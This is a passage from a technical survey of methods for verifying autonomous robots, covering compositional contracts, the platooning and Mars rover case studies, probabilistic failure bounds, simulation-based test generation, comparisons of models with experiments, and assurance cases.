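Luckcuck and colleagues have developed a method that uses contracts to verify robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages. Engineers simplify the network of nodes by hand, write a contract for each remaining node and check that the contracts fit together. They then verify each node with a method that suits it, such as testing for a trained detector and proof for a planner.

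For nodes in a row, the contracts fit if each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption:

(G₁ ⇒ A₂) ∧ (G₂ ⇒ A₃) ∧ … ∧ (Gₙ₋₁ ⇒ Aₙ)

If each node's guarantee satisfies the next node's assumption, and the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee eventually holds. *Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, gives an example in which a planner passes plans to an agent that chooses the shortest. The agent assumes that every plan includes the place the rover has to inspect. If the planner guaranteed only that its plans avoided obstacles, the contracts would not fit together, and the engineers would learn this before verifying either node.

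Some of the method's steps depend on human judgement. Engineers may leave out nodes with a good track record, such as the standard ROS library for path planning, and the argument then does not cover faults in those nodes. Luckcuck and colleagues also do not require a formal link between a contract and the method used to verify its node, so a person has to decide whether test results support a guarantee.

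They leave differences in speed between nodes to future work. Suppose the hospital robot's detector sends ten reports a second and its decision program reads every second one. If a person appears in only one report, the decision program might never read that report, even though each node handles its own inputs correctly.

*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) discusses how to define confidence in the verification, because the evidence varies so much between nodes. *Verification for space robotics* gives the example of a rover with four nodes, to each of which engineers could apply ordinary testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods. They use 9 of the 12 possible combinations of node and method, so the score is 75%.

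This score counts the methods used, not their results, so it is not the probability that the rover works. The example's vision system receives only ordinary testing, but the score would still be 75% if that system had gone unchecked and the hardware interface had been formally verified instead.

### Joining timed and untimed proofs

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a human. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the procedures for joining and leaving a platoon. Each vehicle has an agent that handles requests, and the lead vehicle's agent decides whether another vehicle may join.

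AJPF can check the agents' choices but not deadlines, which matter on a motorway. The researchers therefore also used Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks. Each tool worked with a detailed version of one half of the system and a simplified version of the other.

| | AJPF | Uppaal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | The actual programs | Small automata without beliefs or plans |
| Vehicle control and messages | Inputs that can arrive in any order | Automata with clocks |
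| Result | A vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to join | If a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the neighbouring vehicle has already widened the gap in front of it |

The team proved that such results can be joined. In *Compositional Verification* (2025), a set of seminar slides, Trélat outlines the proof. For two vehicles, let V be the vehicle control, A the agents and M the messages between the vehicles, with a prime (′) for each simplified version and ∥ for "running together with". The proof has two premises:

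V′ᵢ ∥ Aᵢ ∥ M′ ⊨ φₐ, for each agent

V₁ ∥ A′₁ ∥ M ∥ A′₂ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

Here φₐ is the property of the agents and φₜ is the timing property. The simplified inputs V′ and M′ include everything the real vehicle and messages could supply, so φₐ also holds with the detailed versions. If the simplified agents have the same timing as the real ones, φₜ also holds for the real ones, and the complete platoon satisfies φₐ ∧ φₜ.

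Dennis concludes that a vehicle never starts to join unless its neighbour has made room. The AJPF result concerns a vehicle that believes it has the leader's agreement, while the Uppaal result concerns one that has received it. The conclusion therefore also requires that a vehicle believes it has the agreement only if it has received it. If a corrupted message gave the vehicle a false belief, both results could hold and the vehicle could still start to join before its neighbour had made room.

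The simplified agents are another weak point. The researchers built these automata by hand and left out details such as how an agent handles an agreement it never requested. They extracted temporal formulas from the automata to compare them with the agent programs. The comparison is good evidence that the order of events matches, but the formulas did not cover timing.

The proof also assumes that an agent decides instantly. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 3 metres during a decision that takes a tenth of a second. If the gap is barely large enough, the engineers need to measure the decision time and add it to the Uppaal model.

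Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, later added reasoning about space. Each vehicle has a reservation, the part of the road it needs to operate safely. To change lanes, a vehicle first claims space in the new lane, and turns the claim into a reservation only once it has decided that the change is safe.

### Four tools for a simulated Mars rover

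People on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and messages take 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) adds a decision-making agent to a simulated Curiosity. The agent patrols a set of waypoints and skips any with dangerous radiation. The rover's arm and mast must be open to collect data, but opening them is unsafe in high wind.

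The researchers used three tools to verify different parts before the rover ran:

| Tool | Part | Examples of what it proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AJPF | The agent program | After the agent orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there |
| Dafny, a program verifier | A model of how the agent responds to its surroundings | The agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready; if wind and radiation are both below 5, it classes conditions as "Fine" |
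| FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A model of the messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Each command starts on the right device, and the sender eventually receives a result |

They used a fourth tool, ROSMonitoring, to check during the simulation that the assumptions in the Dafny model held.

No single tool could have done all of this, since AJPF checks only agent programs and FDR4 does not check beliefs. But the researchers left linking the verification results to future work, and the separate results don't by themselves establish a claim about the whole robot. For example, nobody has proved that the rover reaches the waypoint. The researchers used AJPF to show that the agent will believe it has arrived, and FDR4 to show that the agent will receive some message from the wheels. That message could be that the wheels are stuck, in which case the rover has not arrived.

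The condition about "Fine" is also too weak for the safety requirement. It requires the program to report "Fine" when wind and radiation are low, but on its own it does not stop the program from reporting "Fine" when radiation is dangerous. The safety requirement needs the reverse condition, that if the program reports "Fine", wind and radiation are low.

The study did not model the battery and assumed that the rover always had enough power. A contract for the whole rover would have to include this assumption, and another component would have to guarantee it.

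### When components sometimes fail

These contracts assume that each component always meets its guarantee, but no real detector does. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023), which develops contracts for an aircraft taxiing from the gate to the runway, lists probabilistic contracts among the areas that need more work. However, a simple calculation is enough to add failure rates to a logical proof.

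Suppose the hospital robot completes a delivery if five steps all work: it loads the medicine, gets through the doors, avoids people, finds the ward and unlocks its drawer. Each step fails in 2% of deliveries. If the failures are independent, the proportion of deliveries that fail is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The steps may not fail independently. The share of deliveries that fail is highest, at 10%, if no two steps ever fail in the same delivery, because each step then causes a different 2% of deliveries to fail. It is lowest, at 2%, if all five steps always fail together.

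The upper limit holds under any kind of dependence. If a proof shows that the robot meets its specification whenever n guarantees and assumptions hold, and these fail with probabilities ε₁ to εₙ, then:

P(robot violates its specification) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The probability that the robot fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that its components fail, because the robot can fail only if at least one of them does. The sum must also include the probability that an assumption about the world is false. The proof that the hospital robot stops in time assumes that nobody walks faster than 1 metre per second, so if somebody does in 3% of encounters, the engineers must add 3%, however good the detector is.

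The rates also need to be in the same unit. The detector's limit of 1% is per encounter. If the robot meets ten people during a delivery, the detector may miss at least one of them in up to 10% of deliveries.

This method can require a lot of testing. If the hospital allows 1% of deliveries to fail and the engineers divide this equally, each of the five steps may fail in at most 0.2% of deliveries. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,497 failure-free trials of each step. Each of the five limits has a 5% chance of error, so the confidence in all five together could be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident in all five, the engineers need 99% confidence in each limit, which takes 2,301 failure-free trials per step, or 11,505 in total. By contrast, 299 complete, failure-free deliveries would support the 1% claim directly, provided the trials are independent and resemble real use.

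Testing the steps separately is still useful if the trials are easy to repeat, as they may be for a drawer lock that a machine can open and close all night. If the supplier changes the lock, separate testing also lets the engineers repeat only the lock trials and recalculate the combined result, as long as the change doesn't affect the other steps.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often add a second sensor as a backup. Suppose the hospital robot has two cameras, each with its own detector, and it stops if either reports a person. Each misses 2% of people. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person in only 0.04% of encounters:

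0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

But darkness affects both cameras. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in the dark, and each detector misses 20% of people there and nobody in the light. Each still misses 2% overall. Even if the misses in the dark are otherwise independent, both detectors miss the same person in 0.4% of encounters:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004

That is ten times as often as the first calculation predicted. If both detectors always miss the same people in the dark, the rate is 2% and the second camera adds nothing. A laser scanner would be a better backup because it supplies its own light, but other shared causes, such as a flat battery, could still make both it and the camera fail.

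Common causes have the opposite effect on the five delivery steps. If darkness makes several steps fail in the same delivery, fewer deliveries fail than if the same failures were spread out. When failures tend to coincide, assuming they are independent is therefore cautious for steps that must all work, but dangerous for backups.

Engineers can use a dependent failure analysis to look for common causes, which are events that could disable several parts at once. Farrell and colleagues report that the team behind the mine-inspection drone included one in its safety work. Many such events are possible in a mine, such as dust covering every sensor.

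### Rates that depend on the robot's decisions

An average failure rate applies only to the mix of situations in which somebody measured it. The robot's decisions can change that mix. Suppose the hospital robot's detector misses 0.5% of people in the bright main corridors and 5.5% in a dim staff corridor. In the supplier's trials, one encounter in ten was in the staff corridor, so the average was:

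0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

The hospital then forbids the robot to carry medicine through the waiting room. The new decision program obeys this rule by using the staff corridor more often, and half of the robot's encounters now happen there:

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%

The robot now misses three times as many people, even though the detector is unchanged and a model checker may have proved that the new program is correct. The engineers can no longer use the supplier's figure of 1%, although it was accurate.

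The simplest remedy is to state a separate guarantee for the detector in each situation. The hospital would then see that the staff corridor fails the 1% requirement whatever route the program chooses, and could install better lights. This works if the engineers know which situations matter. They could easily overlook a situation that the robot itself creates, such as a view that is always partly blocked because the robot has learned to drive close behind trolleys.

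Engineers can also analyse the detector and the decision program together. A large network is too complex to include directly, so Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* proposes using simpler abstractions in place of components that are hard to analyse. For the hospital robot, the abstraction could be a table of miss rates by corridor, lighting and distance. A probabilistic model checker could then calculate how often the robot would hit somebody with a particular decision program.

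The table also has to include what has just happened, because a detector that misses someone in one image may well miss them again in the next. The engineers need to measure how often it misses the same person repeatedly, which requires trials with sequences of images from a moving robot.

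## Testing the whole robot and comparing tests with proofs

An argument built from component results covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. If nobody considered that the hospital robot might drop its medicine while turning a corner, no contract rules that out. Engineers also test the complete robot because it can fail in ways they did not think of.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and describes the four parts of a test case. The precondition is the state before the test, such as the robot driving down a corridor with medicine on board. The input is what the testers do, such as sending a patient out of a side room. The expected outcome is what the robot should do in response, in this case stop before touching the patient. The postcondition is the state afterwards, such as the medicine still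 being in its drawer.

Tests that people write by hand cover only the situations they thought of, even in a simulator. Engineers can use programs to generate others.

### Generating tests and measuring coverage

BERT 2 is a humanoid torso with two arms at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and one of its tasks is to hand objects to people. The person activates the robot by voice. It picks up the object, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. Its sensors then check whether the person is looking at the object, whether they are pulling on it and whether their hand is on it. The robot should let go only if all three readings are positive.

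In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues tested the 212 Python statements that control the handover. They used coverage-driven verification, a method from chip design. Coverage is the share of a list, such as the program's statements or requirements, that the tests have reached. One program generates tests, a second runs them in the simulator, a third checks the robot's response and a fourth records coverage. The engineers then generate more tests to reach what the earlier tests missed.

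The generator first produces a sequence of human actions, such as "activate the robot, wait, say you are ready, look at the object". It then fills in the numbers, for example speaking for 5 seconds and waiting for 2.

The team produced the sequences in three ways. Random tests combined human actions in any order. Constrained tests were also random, but the person always activated the robot. For model-based tests, the team wrote a small model of the person and the robot, then used a model checker to find a run in which a chosen event happens, such as the robot letting go. They kept only the person's actions from that run, because the robot's actions have to come from the real code.

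The numbers of tests that triggered four of the checks were:

| Check | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If all three readings are positive, the robot lets go | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| If any reading is negative, the robot holds on | 30 | 94 | 2 |
| The gripper does not close on a nearby hand | 46 | 100 | 4 |
| If the robot hits the person, its hand is moving slowly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

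The 200 random and constrained tests found no violation of the first rule, but only because the simulated person never behaved well enough to receive the object. Without the coverage figures, the team could have mistaken this for evidence that the rule worked.

Random tests were still useful. A second coverage list paired each thing the person might do with each way the robot might respond, giving 20 pairs that correct code could reach. The random tests reached seven of them, including cases where the person never activated the robot. The team aimed model-based tests at the other 13, and the two sets of tests together reached all 20.

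A program can have full test coverage and still be wrong. If a programmer wrote a stopping distance of 0.2 metres instead of 2, a test in an empty corridor would run that line without exposing the mistake. Coverage also can't reveal a missing rule about fire exits, because there is no line to run. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) cites a finding that researchers often under-report the adequacy of their tests or define it inconsistently, so a coverage figure means little without the list of items it was measured against.

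### Writing the checks

Engineers can't watch thousands of simulated runs, so they write assertion monitors, small programs that wait for a trigger and then test a condition. For BERT 2's rule about closing its gripper, the trigger is the command to close. The monitor then gets the position of the person's hand from the simulator and reports a failure if that hand is within 5 centimetres of the robot's.

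The simulator supplies the true positions, so this check does not depend on the robot's sensors. In later tests on the real robot, the monitors for speed and distance had to use the robot's own measurements. A faulty sensor could then give the robot and the monitor the same wrong measurement.

The monitors exposed a design flaw. The robot's hand exceeded the limit of 250 millimetres per second in all 204 tests, and in one model-based test it hit the person while moving faster than that.

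### Searching for a violation

Many random tests cover easy situations. In search-based testing, a program uses the result of each test to choose the next. Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. The program simulates a patient who leaves a side room 3 seconds into the run, and the robot's closest approach is 1.4 metres. When the patient leaves at 4 seconds, the closest approach is 0.8 metres, and at 4.5 seconds it is 0.6 metres. The program keeps trying later departures and finds a violation at 4.7 seconds. Pass-or-fail results alone would not have shown that the earlier tests were getting closer to a violation.

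Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, applied this method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. They started with five simple layouts of boxes, cylinders and walls. Their tool, Surrealist, moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

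This produced 429 tests for one experimental navigation program, which reached its goal in 40.3% of them. The program had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes the robot entered a gap and came so close to an obstacle that a safety function stopped it, and sometimes the program avoided a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

A second program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests. That comparison favours the second program, because Surrealist had generated the tests to make the first one fail. When Surrealist generated 422 new tests aimed at the second program, that program's success rate fell to 68.3%, still far above the first program's 40.3%, so the improvement was probably real. These rates don't estimate how often the robot would succeed at a customer's site, because the search selected difficult layouts.

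A search can also return the same failure many times. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* describes another tool, AmbieGen, which rewards tests for being different from each other as well as difficult.

ANYmal's manufacturer, ANYbotics, used Surrealist for six months. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it themselves. One wrote that they would still retest the robot in the real world. The simulated obstacles had simple shapes and never moved. Field tests of the company's released software revealed two new types of failure, and the engineers then used Surrealist to generate tests aimed at them.

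### Three methods, three success rates

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2020) returns to BERT 2 and compares a formal model, simulation and physical experiments. In the task, the robot hands a person a table leg so that they can assemble a table together. The main requirement was that the robot succeed at least 95% of the time in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

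| Evidence, in the order the team produced it | Successful handovers |
| --- | --- |
| First formal model | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| People with the real robot | 88 of 100 |
| Adjusted simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Adjusted formal model | 88.0% |

The team built the first formal model in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. The modelled person always did the right thing, and each sensor was right 95% of the time, a figure that was a guess. The robot kept taking readings until all three were positive or 100 seconds had passed. In the model, the robot could not drop the table leg.

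In the first simulations, the researchers saw the leg fall from the robot's hand. Their original monitor would have missed this failure, because it started only when the sensors reported that the person was ready. They wrote a new monitor that started when the robot grasped the leg, and it recorded 80 successes in 100 runs. The robot dropped the leg in the other 20.

The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times without a person, and it dropped the leg three times. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each. Eight had a background in robotics, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Twelve of these 100 handovers failed. Two were drops, seven happened because the pressure sensor failed to detect the person's pull, and three because the location sensor failed to detect their hand.

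Chance could explain the difference between 80 and 88 successes in 100, so engineers who compared only the totals might have accepted the simulator. Only the causes of failure clearly showed that it was wrong, since the simulated robot failed by dropping the leg and the real one failed mostly because of its sensors.

### A crash that the physical tests missed

The recordings showed why the sensors had failed. Some people pulled too gently to reach the pressure sensor's threshold, and the camera system tracking the leg sometimes lost it briefly and reported it in the wrong place. The researchers added the same tracking error to the simulator. They lowered the simulated person's minimum pull by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, until the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had in the experiments. They also corrected the physics of the robot's grip.

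They then ran 500 simulations. In one, the robot's control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time, and nobody had written code to handle that. The robot therefore never decided whether to let go, which violated two other requirements.

If such a crash happens once in 500 handovers, 100 physical tests have an 82% chance of missing it (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The crash may never happen on the real robot, because the simulator puts a heavy load on the computer. Webster and colleagues added the crash to the formal model as a precaution. Robotics researchers seem to have neglected this kind of problem, since Chur and colleagues found no papers that explicitly tested how robot software performs under increasing load.

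### Per reading or per handover

When the researchers replaced the guessed sensor error rates in the formal model with the measured ones, the success rate was still above 99.999%. The reason was the unit of the error rates. The model treated each reading as a new chance to get the right answer. The pressure and location sensors are both right with a probability of about 0.90, so both are right at least once in five independent rounds with a probability of:

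1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

However, the researchers had measured how many handovers failed, not how many readings failed. Reading the sensor again does not help when someone pulls too gently, because they will probably continue to do so. When the team limited each sensor to one reading per handover, the model's success rate fell to 90.0%.

They then added the drops and the crash:

0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

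The four numbers are the probabilities that the pressure sensor detects the pull (91 of 98 handovers), that the location sensor detects the hand (95 of 98), that the robot does not drop the leg (98 of 100) and that the program does not crash (499 of 500). The first three come from the physical experiments and the last from simulation.

The robot succeeded in 88 of 100 handovers, so it met the 60% requirement and failed the 95% one. The 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93%, which supports both conclusions. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the handovers as independent. Two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures, while four had none. A different group of ten could easily have produced a noticeably different rate.

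With the wrong unit in the formal model, the robot would have qualified for factory use. PRISM calculated correctly from that model, so checking the calculation would not have exposed the error.

### Whether the results corroborate each other

Webster and colleagues claim too much for the final agreement at 88% when they argue that agreement between the three methods gives more confidence in the success rate than the experiments alone. They divided the 12 failures into types, entered the rate of each type into the formal model and multiplied the results back together, so the answer had to be close to 88%. They also tuned the simulator to reproduce the failure rates from the same 100 handovers. If the volunteers had succeeded only 70 times, the same procedure would have produced two models that agreed on about 70%.

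The paper gives the average of the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ± 0.1% measures how closely the tuned models match the experiment. The uncertainty about the real robot is still at least as wide as the 80% to 93% range from the physical tests.

The comparison was much more useful while the methods disagreed. The simulation revealed a type of failure missing from the formal model, and the experiments showed that the simulated grip was too weak. The formal model's implausibly high result led the team to the units error. All three discoveries improved the models, but the fact that the results finally matched adds little evidence about the success rate.

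A fresh prediction would be a real test of the models. The researchers could fix every number in them, change something about the robot and calculate the new success rate before running the experiment. Suppose they make the pressure sensor sensitive enough to detect every gentle pull. The formal model then predicts:

0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.948

If the model is right, 100 new handovers should produce between 90 and 99 successes about 98% of the time. A result of 80 would show that the model was missing something. For example, the more sensitive sensor might register the robot's own movement as a pull, causing the robot to release the leg too early. The prediction is also useful for design because it implies that repairing the pressure sensor alone would leave the robot just short of the factory requirement.

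Repeating the experiment with ten new people and an unchanged robot would be a weaker test of the models. It would show whether the 88% holds for other people, but not whether the models can predict the effect of a change to the robot.

### Requirements that the tests did not reach

The study also checked other requirements, without trying to make the methods agree:

| Requirement | Real robot | Adjusted simulation | Formal model |
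| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the person is not ready, do not hand over the leg | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| If the person is ready, hand over the leg | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Move slowly within 10 centimetres of the person | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not modelled |

The second row shows how a definition can change a result. In simulation, "the person is ready" meant that the sensors reported it, so the monitor checked whether the robot decided correctly given its information, and the robot always did. In the experiments, "ready" described the actual person, so every sensor error counted as a failure. Both results are correct, but only the experimental one concerns whether people receive the table leg.

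The first row is more worrying, because if the robot lets go before the person has hold of the leg, the leg could land on somebody's foot. The volunteers were trying to succeed, so they were ready every time. The simulated person was always ready too, and the 53 tests that counted were ones in which a sensor wrongly reported that the person was not ready. For the formal model, the researchers assumed that the sensors never report an unready person as ready, because no such error had occurred in the experiments. But the error could not have occurred there, since the volunteers were always ready. So none of the three methods tested whether the sensors could make the robot let go too soon.

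The last two rows show why the physical methods were necessary. The formal model had no speeds or distances, and adding them would have made it much larger. The simulated hand never came within 10 centimetres of the person, although this happened regularly with real people.

### From a simulated arm to a real one

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, studied a robot arm that grasps a spent rocket motor and pulls it towards a spacecraft. The system was almost complete when they began verifying it. They wrote 20 requirements in FRET, proved several of them for a model of the software that chooses where to grasp, and wrote monitors for eight of the 20. They ran the monitors on recordings from a simulator and from a laboratory rig with real arms.

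To test the monitors, the researchers introduced a fault by reducing the grip force to 40 newtons. The rocket motor slipped out of the gripper as the arm pulled, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. The test confirms that these two monitors work, but one fault is not enough to estimate what share of faults the full set of monitors would detect.

Two requirements held in simulation and failed on the real rig:

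| Original requirement | Problem with the real hardware | Revised requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | This was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

The simulated arm could meet both requirements, so more simulated runs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers based the new limits on experimental results. Revising a requirement is reasonable if the original was stricter than the task needs, but meeting a limit that engineers chose because the robot could meet it does not show that the robot is good enough. The injected fault showed that 40 newtons was too little. Before anyone relies on the new limit, somebody should show that 100 newtons is enough to hold real debris.

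Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One required the target to be motionless before the arm touches it. That was true in the laboratory because nobody set the target moving, but a spacecraft would need a way to check it.

Another requirement was that the software generate "several candidate grasping points". It was translated into a formula that required the number of candidates to be at least zero, so a program that never found a grasping point would satisfy it.

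The proofs also covered a model rather than the original Python program. The researchers had to replace some library functions with simplified versions. If a filter would remove every point from the camera's three-dimensional image, the model keeps the original image. The proof that the image is never empty relies on this rule, so the engineers need to confirm that the real software also follows it.

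### Accidents too rare to test for

Very low accident rates are hard to establish by testing. Leahy and colleagues give a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets it takes about 3 million accident-free hours, by the same calculation as for the detector's clean record.

One hundred robots running continuously accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 3.4 years without an accident. To allow for one accident, the supplier has to plan for about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years.

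The software would also have to stay the same throughout. If the supplier updates it every three months and cannot show that the old results still apply, each version gets only 219,000 hours of testing. Even with no accidents, that is only enough to support an upper limit of about 14 accidents per million hours.

Simulation can supply the hours of testing, but it can miss failures that occur on the real robot. BERT 2's simulator ran at 0.8 times real speed, so 1,000 copies running in parallel could simulate 3 million hours in about five months. However, its first version did not reproduce the sensor failures that caused most of the real robot's unsuccessful handovers, so running it for longer would not have revealed them.

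Testers can do better when they know which situation is dangerous and how often it occurs. Suppose a fire alarm catches the hospital robot in front of an exit once in 10,000 hours of operation. If the robot fails to clear the exit in at most 1% of those cases, it causes fewer than one blocked evacuation per million hours:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 hours = 1 per million hours

To support the 1% figure, a hospital would need to stage 299 alarms without a failure, which it could do in a few weeks. But failures at blocked exits could then account for all the accidents the hospital allows. If it divides that allowance equally among ten equally common dangerous situations, the robot may fail in only 0.1% of cases in each, and each situation needs 2,995 staged trials without a failure. The calculation also leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody has listed.

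## Presenting the evidence for approval

By now the hospital robot's supplier has a hazard analysis, trial records, a model-checking report and many simulated runs. The person who must approve the robot did none of this work and cannot repeat it, so the supplier writes an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

### What an assurance case contains

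Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the notation's six elements, which could apply to the hospital robot as follows.

| Element | Role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim about the system | The robot stops before touching anyone in at least 99% of encounters |
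| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue about the detector, the program and the brakes, then add up the distances |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | Records of 299 staged encounters without a miss |
| Context | The meaning of terms and the conditions of use | "Anyone" includes people in wheelchairs |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Nobody walks faster than 1 metre per second |
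| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | The hospital's reasons for tolerating a 1% miss rate |

A common strategy is to argue that the robot handles each identified hazard. This argument holds only if the analysts identified all the important hazards, so the case should list that as an assumption. Assessors can then challenge it, for example by asking whether anybody consulted the fire-safety officer.

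### A small case for the hospital robot

Suppose the top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for delivering medicines in level, lit corridors. The supplier could support that claim with one branch for each of the three questions.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal specification | The rules about stopping and clearing exits are what the hospital needs | Hazard analysis; reviews by nurses and the fire-safety officer | The analysts found the important hazards |
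| Component capability | The detector sets *person ahead* in time in at least 99% of encounters; the brakes stop the robot within 0.5 metres | Staged encounters; braking tests | The corridors are lit and level |
| Decision correctness | The program stops whenever *person ahead* is true and, if nobody is in the way, leaves the doorway whenever *fire alarm* and *at exit* are true | Model-checking report | All three predicates are true when they should be |

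Each branch looks complete by itself, so an assessor finds missing links by checking whether a claim or piece of evidence supports each entry in the last column. The detector trials support *person ahead*, but nothing in the table supports *fire alarm* or *at exit*. The model checker may have correctly proved that the robot leaves the doorway when both are true, but the real robot could still stay there because no component sets *at exit*. The supplier needs to add and test a component claim, perhaps that the robot's map marks every emergency exit and that the robot always knows its position to within 20 centimetres.

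The assessor should also check that each requirement is covered by a decision claim. If the hospital requires a trapped robot to release its wheels, but no decision claim covers this, nobody has shown that the program ever gives the command.

Two branches can also use the same word differently. For example, the hospital's rule might protect everyone, while the video labellers did not count people in wheelchairs as people. A shared definition of "person" in the context would expose the difference.

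### Generating evidence from a model

An assurance case goes out of date when the supplier changes the software. Yan and her colleagues set out to automate the updates for robots modelled in RoboChart, a language for drawing control software as state machines with an exact mathematical meaning. Their process has four steps:

1. An engineer enters each requirement into a sentence template in a tool called Kapture.
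2. A program converts the sentence into a formal assertion.
3. RoboTool, the RoboChart editor, translates the model for a verification tool, which checks the assertion. FDR checks sequences of events and deadlines, PRISM checks probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle checks that the software can't get stuck.
4. Another program puts the result into the assurance case, replacing a placeholder or an older result.

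Their main example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. It starts with 20 units of charge and uses one per move. The top requirement is to deliver the mail, and the engineers derived three software requirements from the risk of a flat battery:

- For each of the eight offices, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5.
- The robot makes more than 8 moves on average before running out.
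- There is at least one path on which it does not get stuck.

PRISM confirmed all three. The check for each office covered 643,972 states and took about 40 seconds. The programs then replaced the three placeholders in the assurance case with these results.

The requirements are much weaker than the claim they support. A robot that always ran out of power would satisfy the first if it had a 0.125 probability of doing so in each of the eight offices. If 20 units of charge last for 20 moves, the second cannot fail. The third holds even if the robot gets stuck on every path but one. All three could be true of a robot that seldom delivers mail, so although every box in the diagram is filled in, the link from the requirements to the top claim is missing.

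A template can also check less than its English wording suggests. The study includes an industrial painting robot that uses high voltage to charge the paint, which could cause a fire. One requirement is that the software sets the target voltage to zero when the robot's 24-volt supply goes off. The template's wording is that the second event "shall also be seen", but the generated assertion only forbids other events from coming first. It does not require the second event to happen. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for a closely related template. A controller that froze when the supply failed, leaving the target voltage high, would pass. A deadlock check could catch this, but Yan and colleagues did not run one on the painting robot.

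### What the automation saves

Together, the two conversion programs took less than 0.7 seconds for each of the four robots in the study. Entering a requirement by hand took 5 to 10 minutes. Yan and her colleagues estimate that writing an assertion directly takes 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case takes another 1 to 2. By these figures, an expert would save little time on a robot's first version. Engineers save time when the model changes but the requirements do not, because they can repeat all the checks without rewriting anything.

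Engineers still add Isabelle's results to the assurance case by hand. If a check fails, the programs record the failure but not the counterexample, which an engineer has to find in the verification tool.

The largest remaining gap is between the model and the robot. The study checked RoboChart models and assumed they were accurate. The modelled battery loses exactly one unit per move, whereas a real one loses more as it ages or when the robot carries a heavy parcel. The installed program may also differ from the state machines. An assurance case therefore needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the real robot behaves like the model. For a fire-fighting drone modelled in RoboChart, Farrell and colleagues list conformance testing, in which engineers compare the drone's observed behaviour with the model's predictions.

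### Reactions, rules and principles

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides an autonomous system into three layers according to the kind of decision each makes. The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows written rules in normal situations. The principles layer takes over in situations the rules don't cover, and may decide to break a rule. For example, a drone about to crash should enter a forbidden but empty area rather than fall on a crowd.

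| Layer | What the hospital robot would have to show | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions | It brakes within 0.5 metres and stays on course | Tests, simulation and mathematical analysis of the control system |
| Rules | It stops for people and clears exits as specified | Model checking of the decision program, and monitoring in use |
| Principles | If it cannot obey every rule, it puts people's safety before the delivery | Verification of explicit priorities, if the program has any |

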